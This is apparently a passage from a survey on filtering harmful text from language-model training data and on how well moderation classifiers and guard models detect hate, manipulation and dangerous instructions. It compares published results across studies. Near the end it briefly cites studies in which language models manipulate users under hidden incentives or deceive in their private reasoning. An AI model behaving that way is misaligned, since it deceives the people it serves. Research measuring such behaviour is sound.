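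In 2022, self-harm was a single category that included both graphic descriptions and expressions of support. OpenAI's *Moderations*, a reference page for developers, lists three in the current service: "self-harm", "self-harm/intent" and "self-harm/instructions". The intent category is for people who say that they are harming themselves or plan to. Developers would want an app to respond to these people very differently than to someone who posts a guide.

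The separation is still incomplete. The general self-harm category covers both depictions and encouragement, and the instructions category covers both encouragement and instructions. Two newer categories, "illicit" and "illicit/violent", come closer to testing only for instruction, since they cover advice that helps someone commit a wrongful act. The how-to page about the savings would belong in "illicit", while the approving post probably fits none of OpenAI's categories.

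OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category. This is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, so it isn't comparable with F1. The current model scores 0.83 for self-harm intent, 0.67 for self-harm instructions and 0.75 for "illicit", compared with 0.95 for sexual content. Instructions may be harder to detect than intent, but rarer categories also tend to score lower on this measure, so the gap could partly reflect how many examples of each were in the test.

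Other schemes sort harmful text by subject alone. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of moderation systems, uses 11 categories, such as privacy, self-harm and cyber offence, plus a set of harmless texts. Praise of self-harm and instructions for it would fall into the same category.

### Why instruction needs a different test

The writer's attitude to the act separates depiction from endorsement, and a page often gives some sign of it. Instructions can be accurate and express no attitude at all, and most of their readers may have good reasons to want them. Emergency doctors use toxicology handbooks to check which doses of a medicine are dangerous. A report on a software flaw helps administrators repair it, but also helps attackers find it. Mendu and colleagues classify tutorials on "ethical hacking" as topical and guides to fraud as toxic, a distinction that works only when the page's purpose is clear.

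A better test for instruction is how much more a reader could do after reading the text. That depends on whether the text is accurate and complete, which a capable model could perhaps judge from the page. It also depends on how much the reader already knows and how easily they could find the information elsewhere, which the page doesn't show. Instructions, unlike abuse, tend to become more dangerous as their quality improves, so a quality filter will usually keep the most dangerous ones.

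A language model can combine facts from thousands of pages of training data, so it might learn a dangerous procedure even if no single page contains all of it. In that case, a filter that looks for complete guides would have nothing to remove. Some developers therefore filter by subject, removing as much text as they can about a dangerous field regardless of each page's purpose, and then test what the trained model knows.

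### Removing documents about dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* measures the drawbacks of this. Its blocklist contains 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from biology papers. The strictest version of the filter removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8.4% of the pretraining set. Other versions used a neural classifier to restore some of these documents, either throughout training or only in the final stage, which made up about 9% of the training text. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and replaced the removed text so that each model was trained on the same amount.

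| Filter | Questions on weapons-related biology | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier review in the final stage | 34.0% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist, with classifier review throughout | 35.3% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score 25% on the biology questions. In a harder version, which didn't show the model the possible answers together, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored between 24% and 27%. The filtered models also didn't learn the missing material when the researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of it. But they could still use such information when a prompt supplied it, so the filter offers little protection if a model can search the web.

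The effect on general knowledge ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of almost two points. Most of the gain came from one reading test, and the gain may be due more to the replacement text than to the filter. An average over broad tests could also hide a loss in a narrow field, such as harmless virology.

The small loss is surprising because the filter was very imprecise. On the researchers' test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the target material, but only 44% of what it flagged was target material. The classifier didn't remove all of these errors. It still rejected, for example, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

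The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. They set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so it kept only documents it scored as almost certainly harmless. At that threshold it removed 5.0% of the documents in the final training stage, compared with 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5. About 60% of the documents it rejected were therefore scored as more likely harmless than not.

General scores probably held up because most of the lost information also appears on other pages. A model trained without one page about a basketball tournament can still learn about basketball from thousands of others. Writing in a minority dialect or the testimony of a small group of survivors is much harder to replace, so the result doesn't show that imprecise filters are harmless in general.

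*Deep Ignorance* also suggests why filtering worked here when other teams had found that removing toxic text could backfire. It hypothesizes that precise knowledge comes from a few documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests from almost anywhere. In support of this, the researchers tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered text and found that the filtering didn't consistently help the models withstand later harmful training.

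### Removing tokens instead of documents

Deleting a whole document because of a few technical terms is wasteful. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that acts on single tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving closely related knowledge of biology. They defined medicine as clinical knowledge, such as diagnoses and treatments, and excluded public health and psychiatry.

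The filter needs to recognise which tokens are medical in context, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. To label examples, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They selected 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring words to cover phrases like "insert the catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole corpus. It reached an F1 of 0.89 against labels made the same way on new pages.

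The medical tokens were filtered in two ways. Masking leaves them in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never receives it.

A classifier trained for comparison to label whole documents scored even higher on its own task, with an F1 of 0.94, and marked 18% of documents as medical. But only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter can therefore be right about nearly every document and still discard as much harmless text as harmful text. This one would also have kept many documents containing some medical text, since about 77% of all documents had at least one medical token.

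The researchers trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered text needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with medical tokens removed. It needed about 1/30 to match the largest model trained with whole medical documents removed. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions.

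Token filtering did little damage to harmless knowledge. It slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate comparison with smaller models, Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Whenever the two methods damaged medical knowledge equally, token filtering damaged biology knowledge less. Removing more text still made the models worse at everything.

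Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford tested whether models without medical knowledge have similar trouble recognising medical questions, by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

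They suggest that medical questions are easy to notice because they contain words the model was hardly ever trained on, whereas abuse mostly consists of familiar words. In line with this, their filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Developers might therefore find it harder to train a model to refuse some medical questions and answer others.

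Token filtering could also help with depictions of harm, since a thriller with one accurate technical paragraph would lose only that paragraph. Masking might suit quoted abuse, because a model could process the insult as context and learn how people respond to it without being trained to write it. Rathi and Radford tested the method only on medical content, where the unwanted text has a distinctive vocabulary. It would be harder to apply to the approving post about the stolen savings, where no single word is the problem.

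The filter also selects text by subject, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so it removes both a doctor's reference work and a poisoner's notes. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that information with both good and bad uses is hard to filter correctly before training. They propose that a developer could offer the filtered model to the public and a fully informed one to trusted users, such as hospitals or laboratories. Most of the filter's effect comes from the early part of training, so the developer could produce the second model by adding the missing text later, without starting again. The developer would then decide who may use the knowledge based on information about the user, which no filter can get from a web page.

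## Polite manipulation and other harm without offensive words

Rathi and Radford could filter medical content token by token because medical text has its own vocabulary, which polite manipulation lacks. The letter to Aunt Rose contains a question about her hip, a mention of her bank and an offer to help with a form. Thousands of honest letters contain the same things, and a toxicity classifier would probably score this one close to zero.

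The letter scores low for two reasons, and developers can fix only the first, which is the training labels. Annotators for toxicity datasets mostly judge whether a comment is rude, and the letter isn't, so even an annotator who was sure it was a fraud would have to label it non-toxic. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that would make people leave a discussion, which fits manipulation especially badly because a manipulator wants the other person to stay. Developers can fix the labels by asking annotators a different question.

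The second reason is that the letter doesn't contain the facts that make it a fraud. An honest nephew could send the same letter word for word if the bank's request were real and Helen were a cousin who upsets her aunt by talking about money. To tell the honest letter from the fraudulent one, a reader would need to know what the writer knows, wants and conceals, much as judging a reclaimed slur can require knowing who wrote it.

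Implicit hate, which expresses contempt for a group without slurs or threats, is usually an easier case than manipulation because a reader with some general knowledge can often recognise it from the text alone. Tests on implicit hate therefore mostly measure the first of the two problems that manipulation involves.

### Early tests of Perspective API

Motherboard's *Google's Anti-Bullying AI Mistakes Civility for Decency* (2017), a technology news article, gives some of the first examples. "This is awesome" scored 3% for toxicity, "This is fucking awesome" scored 98%, and "Women are not as smart as men" scored only 4%. The reporter chose these sentences to make a point, so they don't show how often such errors happened. Jigsaw replied that its tool was a work in progress.

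*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) reports a more systematic test on transcripts of three television programmes from February 2019. A research assistant marked notably civil or uncivil moments. The team then selected 219 excerpts of about 200 words, most around those moments and the rest at random. Two other people rated each excerpt from 1 (most civil) to 10, without knowing why the team had chosen it.

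| Programme | Average rating by people (1 to 10) | Average Perspective score (0 to 1) | Uncivil turns per episode, marked by a person | Turns per episode scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBS NewsHour | 3.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| The Rachel Maddow Show (MSNBC) | 4.97 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| Hannity (Fox News) | 7.09 | 0.33 | 4.53 | 6.18 |

People found Maddow's programme less civil than PBS, but Perspective ranked them the other way round. Much of the incivility on MSNBC was sarcasm. People gave a rating of 7.63 to an excerpt with a sarcastic prediction that the president would soon announce that he had invented rap music, but Perspective gave it 0.10. Hannity called people "psychos" and "stupid", which is much closer to the language of abusive online comments, and Perspective gave an excerpt with both words 0.80.

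Perspective also rated PBS as less civil than it was. When the researchers put 2,671 words from the programmes into neutral sentences such as "We wrote ___ on the page", words like "Muslim", "killed" and "rape" gave at least one sentence a score of 0.5 or above. Such words appeared in 196 PBS segments and 55 MSNBC segments. A programme could therefore look less civil just because it reported on violence.

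The excerpts aren't a fair sample of each programme, since 81 of the 116 from Hannity surround a moment that the assistant had marked as uncivil. If Perspective's 501-character limit already applied, the service also scored only about the first half of each excerpt. Few developers would want to delete jokes about a president, so missing them isn't necessarily an error for a corpus filter. Jigsaw has since retrained Perspective and is about to close it, so both tests are out of date.

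### Implicit hate on Twitter

For *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues collected tweets from the most-followed accounts of American hate groups, covering eight ideologies. They removed tweets that contained a listed slur or swear word or that an older classifier flagged as offensive. Three crowd workers then labelled each remaining tweet. The majority vote was implicitly hateful for 4,909 tweets, explicitly hateful for 933 and not hateful for 13,291.

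Perspective caught 61.3% of the implicit hate, but only half of the tweets it flagged were hateful. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 35% of the harmless tweets. Training on the right labels helps, but many errors remain. The team's best model, a version of BERT trained on this dataset, caught 73.2% of the implicit hate and wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless tweets.

The trained model missed 36% of the tweets that incited violence by praising hate groups or their ideologies, and 30% of those that presented white people as the real victims of racism. It missed only 9% of the ironic tweets and 6% of the veiled threats. But those last two categories may have been easier for BERT because the team had enlarged them partly with tweets that another BERT model had found.

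ElSherief and colleagues also read 100 of the misses. Some contained coded symbols that a developer could add to a list. Others depended on how the words fitted together, as in "I like him and he's white", where "and" implies a reason. About a quarter depended on how the writer framed a person or group. For example, the headline "three Muslims convicted" could come from an ordinary newspaper, but a hate group's account posts it as one of a series chosen to make Muslims look like criminals. A classifier that scores single tweets can't detect that selection.

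### ToxiGen and the commercial services

In a dataset of real hate speech, most texts that mention minorities are hateful, so a classifier can do well on it by flagging every mention. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, avoided this by having GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, roughly half toxic and half harmless for each group. Of these statements, 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs.

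The ToxiGen paper tested HateBERT by measuring how often it gave a toxic statement a higher score than a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. HateBERT scored 0.57. After training on ToxiGen's statements, which were written by GPT-3, it scored 0.96 on new ones. On three sets written mostly by people, it rose only from between 0.47 and 0.60 to between 0.66 and 0.71, so part of what it had learned was probably GPT-3's style.

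The labels are also imperfect, because they record what the researchers prompted GPT-3 to write. In one check, people judged only about two-thirds of the statements from toxic prompts to be toxic. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Lost in Moderation* by using only statements on which all annotators agreed. In 2024, they tested commercial moderation services on 7,800 of these statements and on 50,000 texts from Civil Comments, a collection of longer and more openly abusive comments.

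| Service | ToxiGen: toxic text missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: toxic text missed | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.9% | 3.3% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% | 39.1% | 1.8% | 58.4% |

All four missed far more of the implicit hate. Google's service missed the least, but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless statements.

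Perspective had some ability to recognise implicit hate, giving toxic statements higher scores than harmless ones about 83% of the time. Its miss rate was still 75.4% because most of the toxic statements scored below the threshold. A developer could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but this would also delete much more of everything else, as in DeepMind's experiment with C4.

### Hostility that sounds reasonable

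In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested newer systems on hostility presented as a reasoned argument about safety, values or tradition. They started with 4,745 hateful posts and used a language model to write three versions of each that keep the hostile position without the abuse. The second and third are more indirect than the first. The table shows the average share that the systems classified as hateful.

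| Systems | Original posts | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three older hate-speech classifiers | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Three guard models | 70.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| Four open language models | 91.1% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 mini | 87.3% | 53.1% | 33.9% | 37.2% |
| All twelve | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

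People didn't always recognise the hostility either. In a sample of 500 posts, at least two of the three annotators could infer a hostile position from 85% of the first versions, 76% of the second and 64% of the third. A reasonable person would therefore also pass some of the texts the systems missed. But even if people recognised the hostility in every text the systems flagged, the systems would have caught only about a third of the recognisable texts in the third version (21.2 out of 64).

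The main test also contains no harmless arguments, so a system that flagged every post about immigration would score very well. Detection was worst on politics and social class, where hostility often resembles an ordinary policy proposal. A filter strict enough to catch these texts might delete a lot of legitimate political debate, and the test would not measure that loss.

Su and colleagues think that the models fail to infer the unstated conclusion. When they added the missing premise to the prompt in one experiment, detection by one small model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 23.0% to 92.4% on the third version. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the premise can be a plainly hostile claim, such as that a group harms the community, and the model may just have reacted to that claim. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) still describes covert hate as a bottleneck for detection and treats hate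 that depends on context as a separate category.

### Manipulation in film dialogue

None of these datasets covers manipulation between two people, which can happen without any hostility to a group. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first datasets for it. The paper defines mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's state of mind or perception for the manipulator's benefit. The dataset's 4,000 dialogues come from film scripts, with the characters' names replaced by "Person1" and "Person2".

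Manipulation is rare in ordinary dialogue, so the team used 175 typical phrases and a classifier to find candidate dialogues. Three students then judged each one, with moderate agreement (kappa 0.596). All three agreed on 2,915 dialogues and judged about 69% of those manipulative.

GPT-4 Turbo, prompted without examples, found 68% of the manipulative dialogues in the test portion of this unanimous set. It also flagged 312 of the set's 899 harmless dialogues, or 35%. Its overall accuracy was 66%, slightly lower than if it had called every dialogue manipulative. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters nearly did that, flagging 895 of the 899 harmless dialogues.

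Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to call a dialogue manipulative if it contained profanity, even when nobody in it was manipulating anyone. Training Llama 2 on existing toxicity datasets, including ToxiGen, didn't noticeably help. Training it on MentalManip raised its accuracy to 77%, but judging by the published figures, it still flagged almost 40% of the harmless dialogues.

A corpus filter with these error rates would delete far too much harmless text. If 1% of a corpus were manipulative, a filter that performed as GPT-4 Turbo did here would delete about 35% of the corpus, and only one in fifty of the deleted pages would be manipulative. The harmless dialogues in the test were harder than average web pages, because the search had flagged them as suspicious, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo. Even so, a filter would need a false positive rate well below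 1% for most of the pages it deleted to be manipulative.

MentalManip shares the fan-fiction labels' drawback for filtering, because it labels depictions of manipulation. A film scene in which a husband convinces his wife that she is losing her mind does not manipulate people who read the script. A filter trained on such scenes would learn to delete plays, novels and survivors' accounts that contain them, but it might fail to catch the letter to Aunt Rose, which has one speaker and no replies from a victim.

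### Datasets since MentalManip

Later researchers have mostly looked for more natural conversations. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) argues that films follow set tropes, and instead uses conversations among several people on reality shows. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduces 5,000 dialogues from web videos, with the hesitations and interruptions that scripts leave out, and compares them with 1,038 courtroom dialogues. People on reality shows may also be performing, but these sources make it less likely that a model merely learns how screenwriters signal a villain.

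By 2026, some research had turned to manipulation by language models. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models in four-turn conversations with a simulated user and scored each conversation for 15 manipulation strategies. The scores are useful for testing chatbots, but they don't help a developer decide which web pages to delete.

### Whether people can label manipulation

A classifier can't learn manipulation from labels unless the people who write the labels can recognise it. Three studies from 2026 give further evidence on whether they can. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, language models talked with people, in some conditions while pursuing a hidden incentive, and two trained annotators rated how manipulative the conversations were. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, online workers answered yes-or-no questions about attempts at influence in conversations between AI agents. In *DECOR*, two experts labelled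 deception in 600 scenarios and could see the model's private reasoning as well as its answer.

| Study | Raters per text | Agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three students | 0.60 |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Two trained annotators | 0.61 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Two online workers | 0.27 |
| *DECOR*, model's answers | Two experts | 0.84 |
| *DECOR*, model's reasoning | Two experts | 0.87 |

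The studies use somewhat different measures, and the second figure comes from only 17 conversations. The two annotators gave the same score, on a scale of 1 to 5, to just 35% of these, but their ratings separated the manipulative conditions from the others almost perfectly. They could evidently tell which conversations were manipulative, even though they disagreed about how manipulative each one was. A filter only has to decide whether a conversation is manipulative, although setting its threshold requires some judgment of degree.

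The high agreement among experts in *DECOR* fits the idea that manipulation depends on what the writer conceals. When annotators can see that a model's reasoning contradicts its reply, they have little reason to disagree. But the experts may also have agreed because of their training or because the scenarios were clear. A direct test would show the reasoning to one group of experts and withhold it from another.

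People can label manipulation from text to some extent. Annotators agreed about as much in MentalManip as ElSherief and colleagues' trained annotators did when sorting implicit hate into types (0.55 to 0.61), and much more than annotators did when assigning trigger warnings to passages of fan fiction (0.35). Disagreement alone is therefore no reason to give up on labelling.

Annotators can also agree and still be wrong, which is a more basic difficulty. All three might call the letter to Aunt Rose a fraud because it urges haste and secrecy, and they would give the honest nephew's letter the same label. Their agreement measures how suspicious a text looks. Labels based on known outcomes, such as letters that a court found fraudulent, would be more reliable, but a classifier trained on them would still have only the letter's text to go on.

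### Filtering by the sentence that might come next

Developers can also look for harmful pages without labelled examples or a list of offensive words. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) at Cohere wrote short statements of views they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American" and a claim that Black people are inferior. A language model then calculated how likely each statement was to follow a page's opening. A racist claim is much more likely to follow white supremacist propaganda than a cake recipe.

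For a page *d* and a set of phrases *t*, the score is

max over *t* of log *p*(*t* | *d*).

The team deleted pages that scored above −4.0, which made up 3.7% of a corpus already filtered with a word blocklist. Perspective gave most of the deleted text scores below 0.5, so the method found pages that both the blocklist and Perspective would have kept.

Eleven employees then read samples of high-scoring and low-scoring pages. "Harmful" here means identity-based hate, propaganda or misinformation.

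| Readers' label | High-scoring pages, proposed for removal | Pages proposed to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Explaining or opposing harmful views | 5.86% | 0.80% |
| Not harmful | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

The high-scoring pages were 14 times as likely to be harmful as the others, but more than nine in ten were not harmful. If they made up the top tenth of the corpus, as the paper's description suggests, that tenth contained about 61% of all the harmful pages. It also contained about 45% of the pages that explain or oppose harmful views, compared with 9% of the harmless pages. The method was much better at finding pages about racism and politics than at identifying their stance, since an essay against racism may well quote a racist claim in its next sentence.

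The paper's examples of deleted pages include a news story about Donald Trump and German cars, and a newspaper's rules asking readers to keep their comments civil. The phrase about Antifa caused both deletions. Phrases about sexism and homophobia worked less well than political ones, possibly because the corpus contained so much news. The model also scored only the start of each page, so it would miss harm further down.

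Despite these errors, a model trained on the filtered text predicted the last word of test passages correctly 67.5% of the time, about as often as one trained on unfiltered text (68.0%). A model trained on text filtered only with the blocklist scored 62.2%. This lower score is puzzling, because the blocklist removed text from both filtered training sets, and the first had a further 3.7% removed. Ngo and colleagues suggest that their method left a better corpus, but differences between training runs could also have contributed.

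The method suits propaganda much better than deception, because a propagandist would willingly add the harmful phrase. "I am going to take your savings" is a very unlikely next sentence in the letter to Aunt Rose because the writer is hiding that intention. A developer could instead try phrases typical of pressure and secrecy, such as "don't tell anyone about this", but those would also fit a page about planning a surprise party.

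### How much manipulation remains in filtered corpora

None of the corpus studies described so far measures how much manipulative text a filter leaves behind. Ngo and colleagues come closest. They found that 0.66% of the pages they proposed to keep were harmful, but they counted hate, propaganda and misinformation. Mendu and colleagues' scheme covers guides to fraud and health disinformation but has no category for a letter that is itself a fraud. The 2026 audit in the next section includes sentences that passed all four of its filters, but it does not count manipulative pages.

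An audit of this kind would be difficult but possible. Researchers could take fraudulent letters and sales pitches from court records, mix them with ordinary web pages, and count how many of the fraudulent texts got through a filter. They could also include genuine letters from banks and relatives, and charity pages that reprint fraudulent letters as warnings. This would measure the filter's errors on known cases. Estimating the total amount of manipulation in a corpus would be much harder, because someone would have to investigate a random sample of pages to find out whether their claims were true and what the writers stood to gain.

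## Filters compared with human readers on the same web pages

Most of the tests described so far used different texts, so their error rates are hard to compare. Two linked audits avoided this problem by running several filters on the same text from Common Crawl. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters and counted whose names the filters removed. Stranisci and colleagues then added guard models and asked two people which sentences they would remove.

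### What developers disclose about their filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier first had to find out which filters developers use. They chose 55 technical reports, mainly on models that ranked high on public leaderboards, searched them for words such as "toxic" and "filter", and sorted the methods into eight types. They concluded that developers had come to disclose less about their filters. The makers of corpora such as C4 and Dolma published their filters in enough detail for outsiders to rerun them, while most recent reports describe filtering in a few general phrases.

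Stranisci and Hardmeier list GPT-4 among the ten models whose reports don't mention harm filtering, but *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) records that OpenAI used a word list and its own classifiers to remove erotic text from GPT-4's training data. The group of ten may therefore be too large. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that most developers who filter by fixed rules don't publish the rules.

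*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures companies' openness more broadly. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and training data was one of the topics on which companies disclosed least. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because the team changed its questions and its selection of companies. Only 3 of the 100 questions concern how companies process their data, so the fall is weak evidence about filters. There are also exceptions, such as *Olmo 3*, which reports even that its blocklist of web addresses removed roughly 1% of documents.

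### Whose names the filters removed

Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples from the August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program found people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database, to get each person's gender and origin. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. The paper uses "post-colonial" to mean, roughly, people from outside the West and members of minorities such as African Americans.

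Two of the filters were word lists: Shutterstock's list of mostly sexual terms, which Google had used to filter C4, and a list of slurs and phrases derived from Hatebase, an online database of hate speech. Three were toxicity classifiers, including profanity-check, an open-source program once used on the Pile. The last two were quality filters, which keep documents that resemble either Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit.

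| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
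| Quality filter, Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically worsen women's underrepresentation, which holds for four of the five filters. With the fifth, Perspective, the difference between Western women and men is about four mentions per sample, and there is no difference between post-colonial women and men.

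The effect on the corpus is small, though. The Shutterstock list lowers women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filter based on Reddit links raises women's share to 24.7%, a much larger change. A developer who wanted more text about women would gain little by dropping the word list, because most of the imbalance was there before any filter ran.

Developers probably want some of these removals. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which isn't among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered text. The audit doesn't show how much of the gap this explains, because removal rates count an advertisement for a pornographic film and an interview with a retired performer the same way. It also covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so the figures exclude a woman without one who blogs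 about her own life.

Other removals were clearly mistakes. One of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list was the phrase "married to", so a filter that deletes every sentence containing a match will delete sentences from many ordinary biographies.

### How far the filters agreed

Of the three toxicity classifiers, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, so Perspective's were mostly a subset of profanity-check's. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did.

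The difference in how many sentences each tool flagged doesn't explain the low overlap. If profanity-check had flagged only sentences that Dolma's classifier also flagged, the overlap would have been 81%. The two agreed on about 950 sentences, a quarter of the roughly 3,860 that at least one of them flagged. Either could be right by its own standard, since one targets profanity and the other hate speech. But a developer who chooses between them for speed or convenience also affects which sentences are removed.

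A developer who uses both must still choose whether to delete only the 950 sentences that both flagged or all 3,860 that either flagged. Maini and colleagues took the second approach with their own two safety scorers, giving each page the higher of its two scores to miss as few unsafe pages as possible. This also combines the false positives of both scorers.

Quality filters are no substitute for harm filters. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and an even larger share of those that a harm filter had flagged. The paper gives that share as 90.5% in its table and 93.5% in its text, in both the 2025 preprint and the published version. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.

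Stranisci and Hardmeier take this result as proof that quality isn't a proxy for safety. Many of the flagged sentences may be harmless, so the result doesn't show how much harmful text the quality filters let through. But it fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that, when whole documents were scored, the more toxic ones tended to have higher quality scores.

### Guard models on web sentences

Stranisci and colleagues moved from names to sentences that mention a gender or a region of the world, taken from the same crawl. On these sentences they ran the two word lists, Dolma's classifier, HateBERT, and three guard models of about the same size: Meta's Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard can also label a text "controversial", which the researchers counted as unsafe.

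The paper gives a total of 308,308 sentences. At least one filter flagged 72,659 of them, and none flagged another 257,210. Those two numbers add up to 329,869, about 21,600 more than the stated total. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it is too small to change the main results.

The table shows how well the guard models agreed with each other and with the Shutterstock list, measured by Cohen's kappa.

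| | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| MD-Judge | 0.34 | | 0.60 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more with a list of 403 words than with Llama Guard 3. None of the guard models agreed much with the other three filters.

Stranisci and colleagues take this as a sign that guard models depend heavily on vocabulary. That may be true, but a guard model that classified every sentence correctly would also agree with the list whenever a sentence with a sexual word was an advertisement for pornography. A better test would give the guard models sex advertisements and health advice containing the same listed words, and compare how often they flag each.

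The guard models disagree partly because their lists of harms differ. On the sentences that no filter flagged, 69% of Llama Guard 3's unsafe verdicts were for intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and demeaning portrayals. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) found a starker difference, with Llama Guard 3 flagging 28% of the therapy material, compared with 2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 1% for Google's ShieldGemma. About 90% of Llama Guard 3's flags were for specialised advice, a category that includes the medical guidance therapists routinely give.

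Models given the same written rules can still disagree. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested a Llama Guard model and Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same company, using the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often passed insults and profanity that the policy explicitly defined as rude, while Llama 4 flagged them. A guard model may keep applying the rules from its training even when a developer supplies different ones.

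### The 2,948 sentences that passed every filter

MD-Judge put 2,948 of the unflagged sentences in its category for toxicity and demeaning portrayals. Stranisci and colleagues count these as harm that all four filters missed, although three of the filters are meant to catch that kind of text.

These 2,948 sentences make up only 1.1% of the 257,210. If MD-Judge wrongly put one harmless sentence in a hundred into this category, its mistakes would account for about 2,570 of them. Some of the 2,948 are surely hateful, but the number measures disagreement between MD-Judge and the filters. Finding out how often MD-Judge was right would require reading a sample.

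Guard models also miss many harmful items, so the true number of harmful sentences among the unflagged ones could be higher. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a moderation-model test that didn't use web sentences, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

A whole page gives a guard model more evidence than a single sentence. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 on 1,498 web pages that they had found by searching for harmful acts, such as cybercrime. GPT-4 had rated each page's stance from 1 (opposes the act) to 5 (directly enables it).

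| Stance of the page | Pages | Flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (opposes the act) | 320 | 18.8% |
| 2 | 300 | 21.0% |
| 3 (neutral) | 274 | 20.4% |
| 4 | 289 | 27.3% |
| 5 (enables the act) | 315 | 39.4% |

Llama Guard 3 was about twice as likely to flag an enabling page as an opposing one, so it distinguished instruction from warning to some extent. Used as a corpus filter, it would still delete nearly a fifth of the warnings and keep three-fifths of the pages that help a reader carry out the act. The stance ratings also came from a model, but they agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample (kappa 0.72).

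### Flag rates for transgender people and Central Americans

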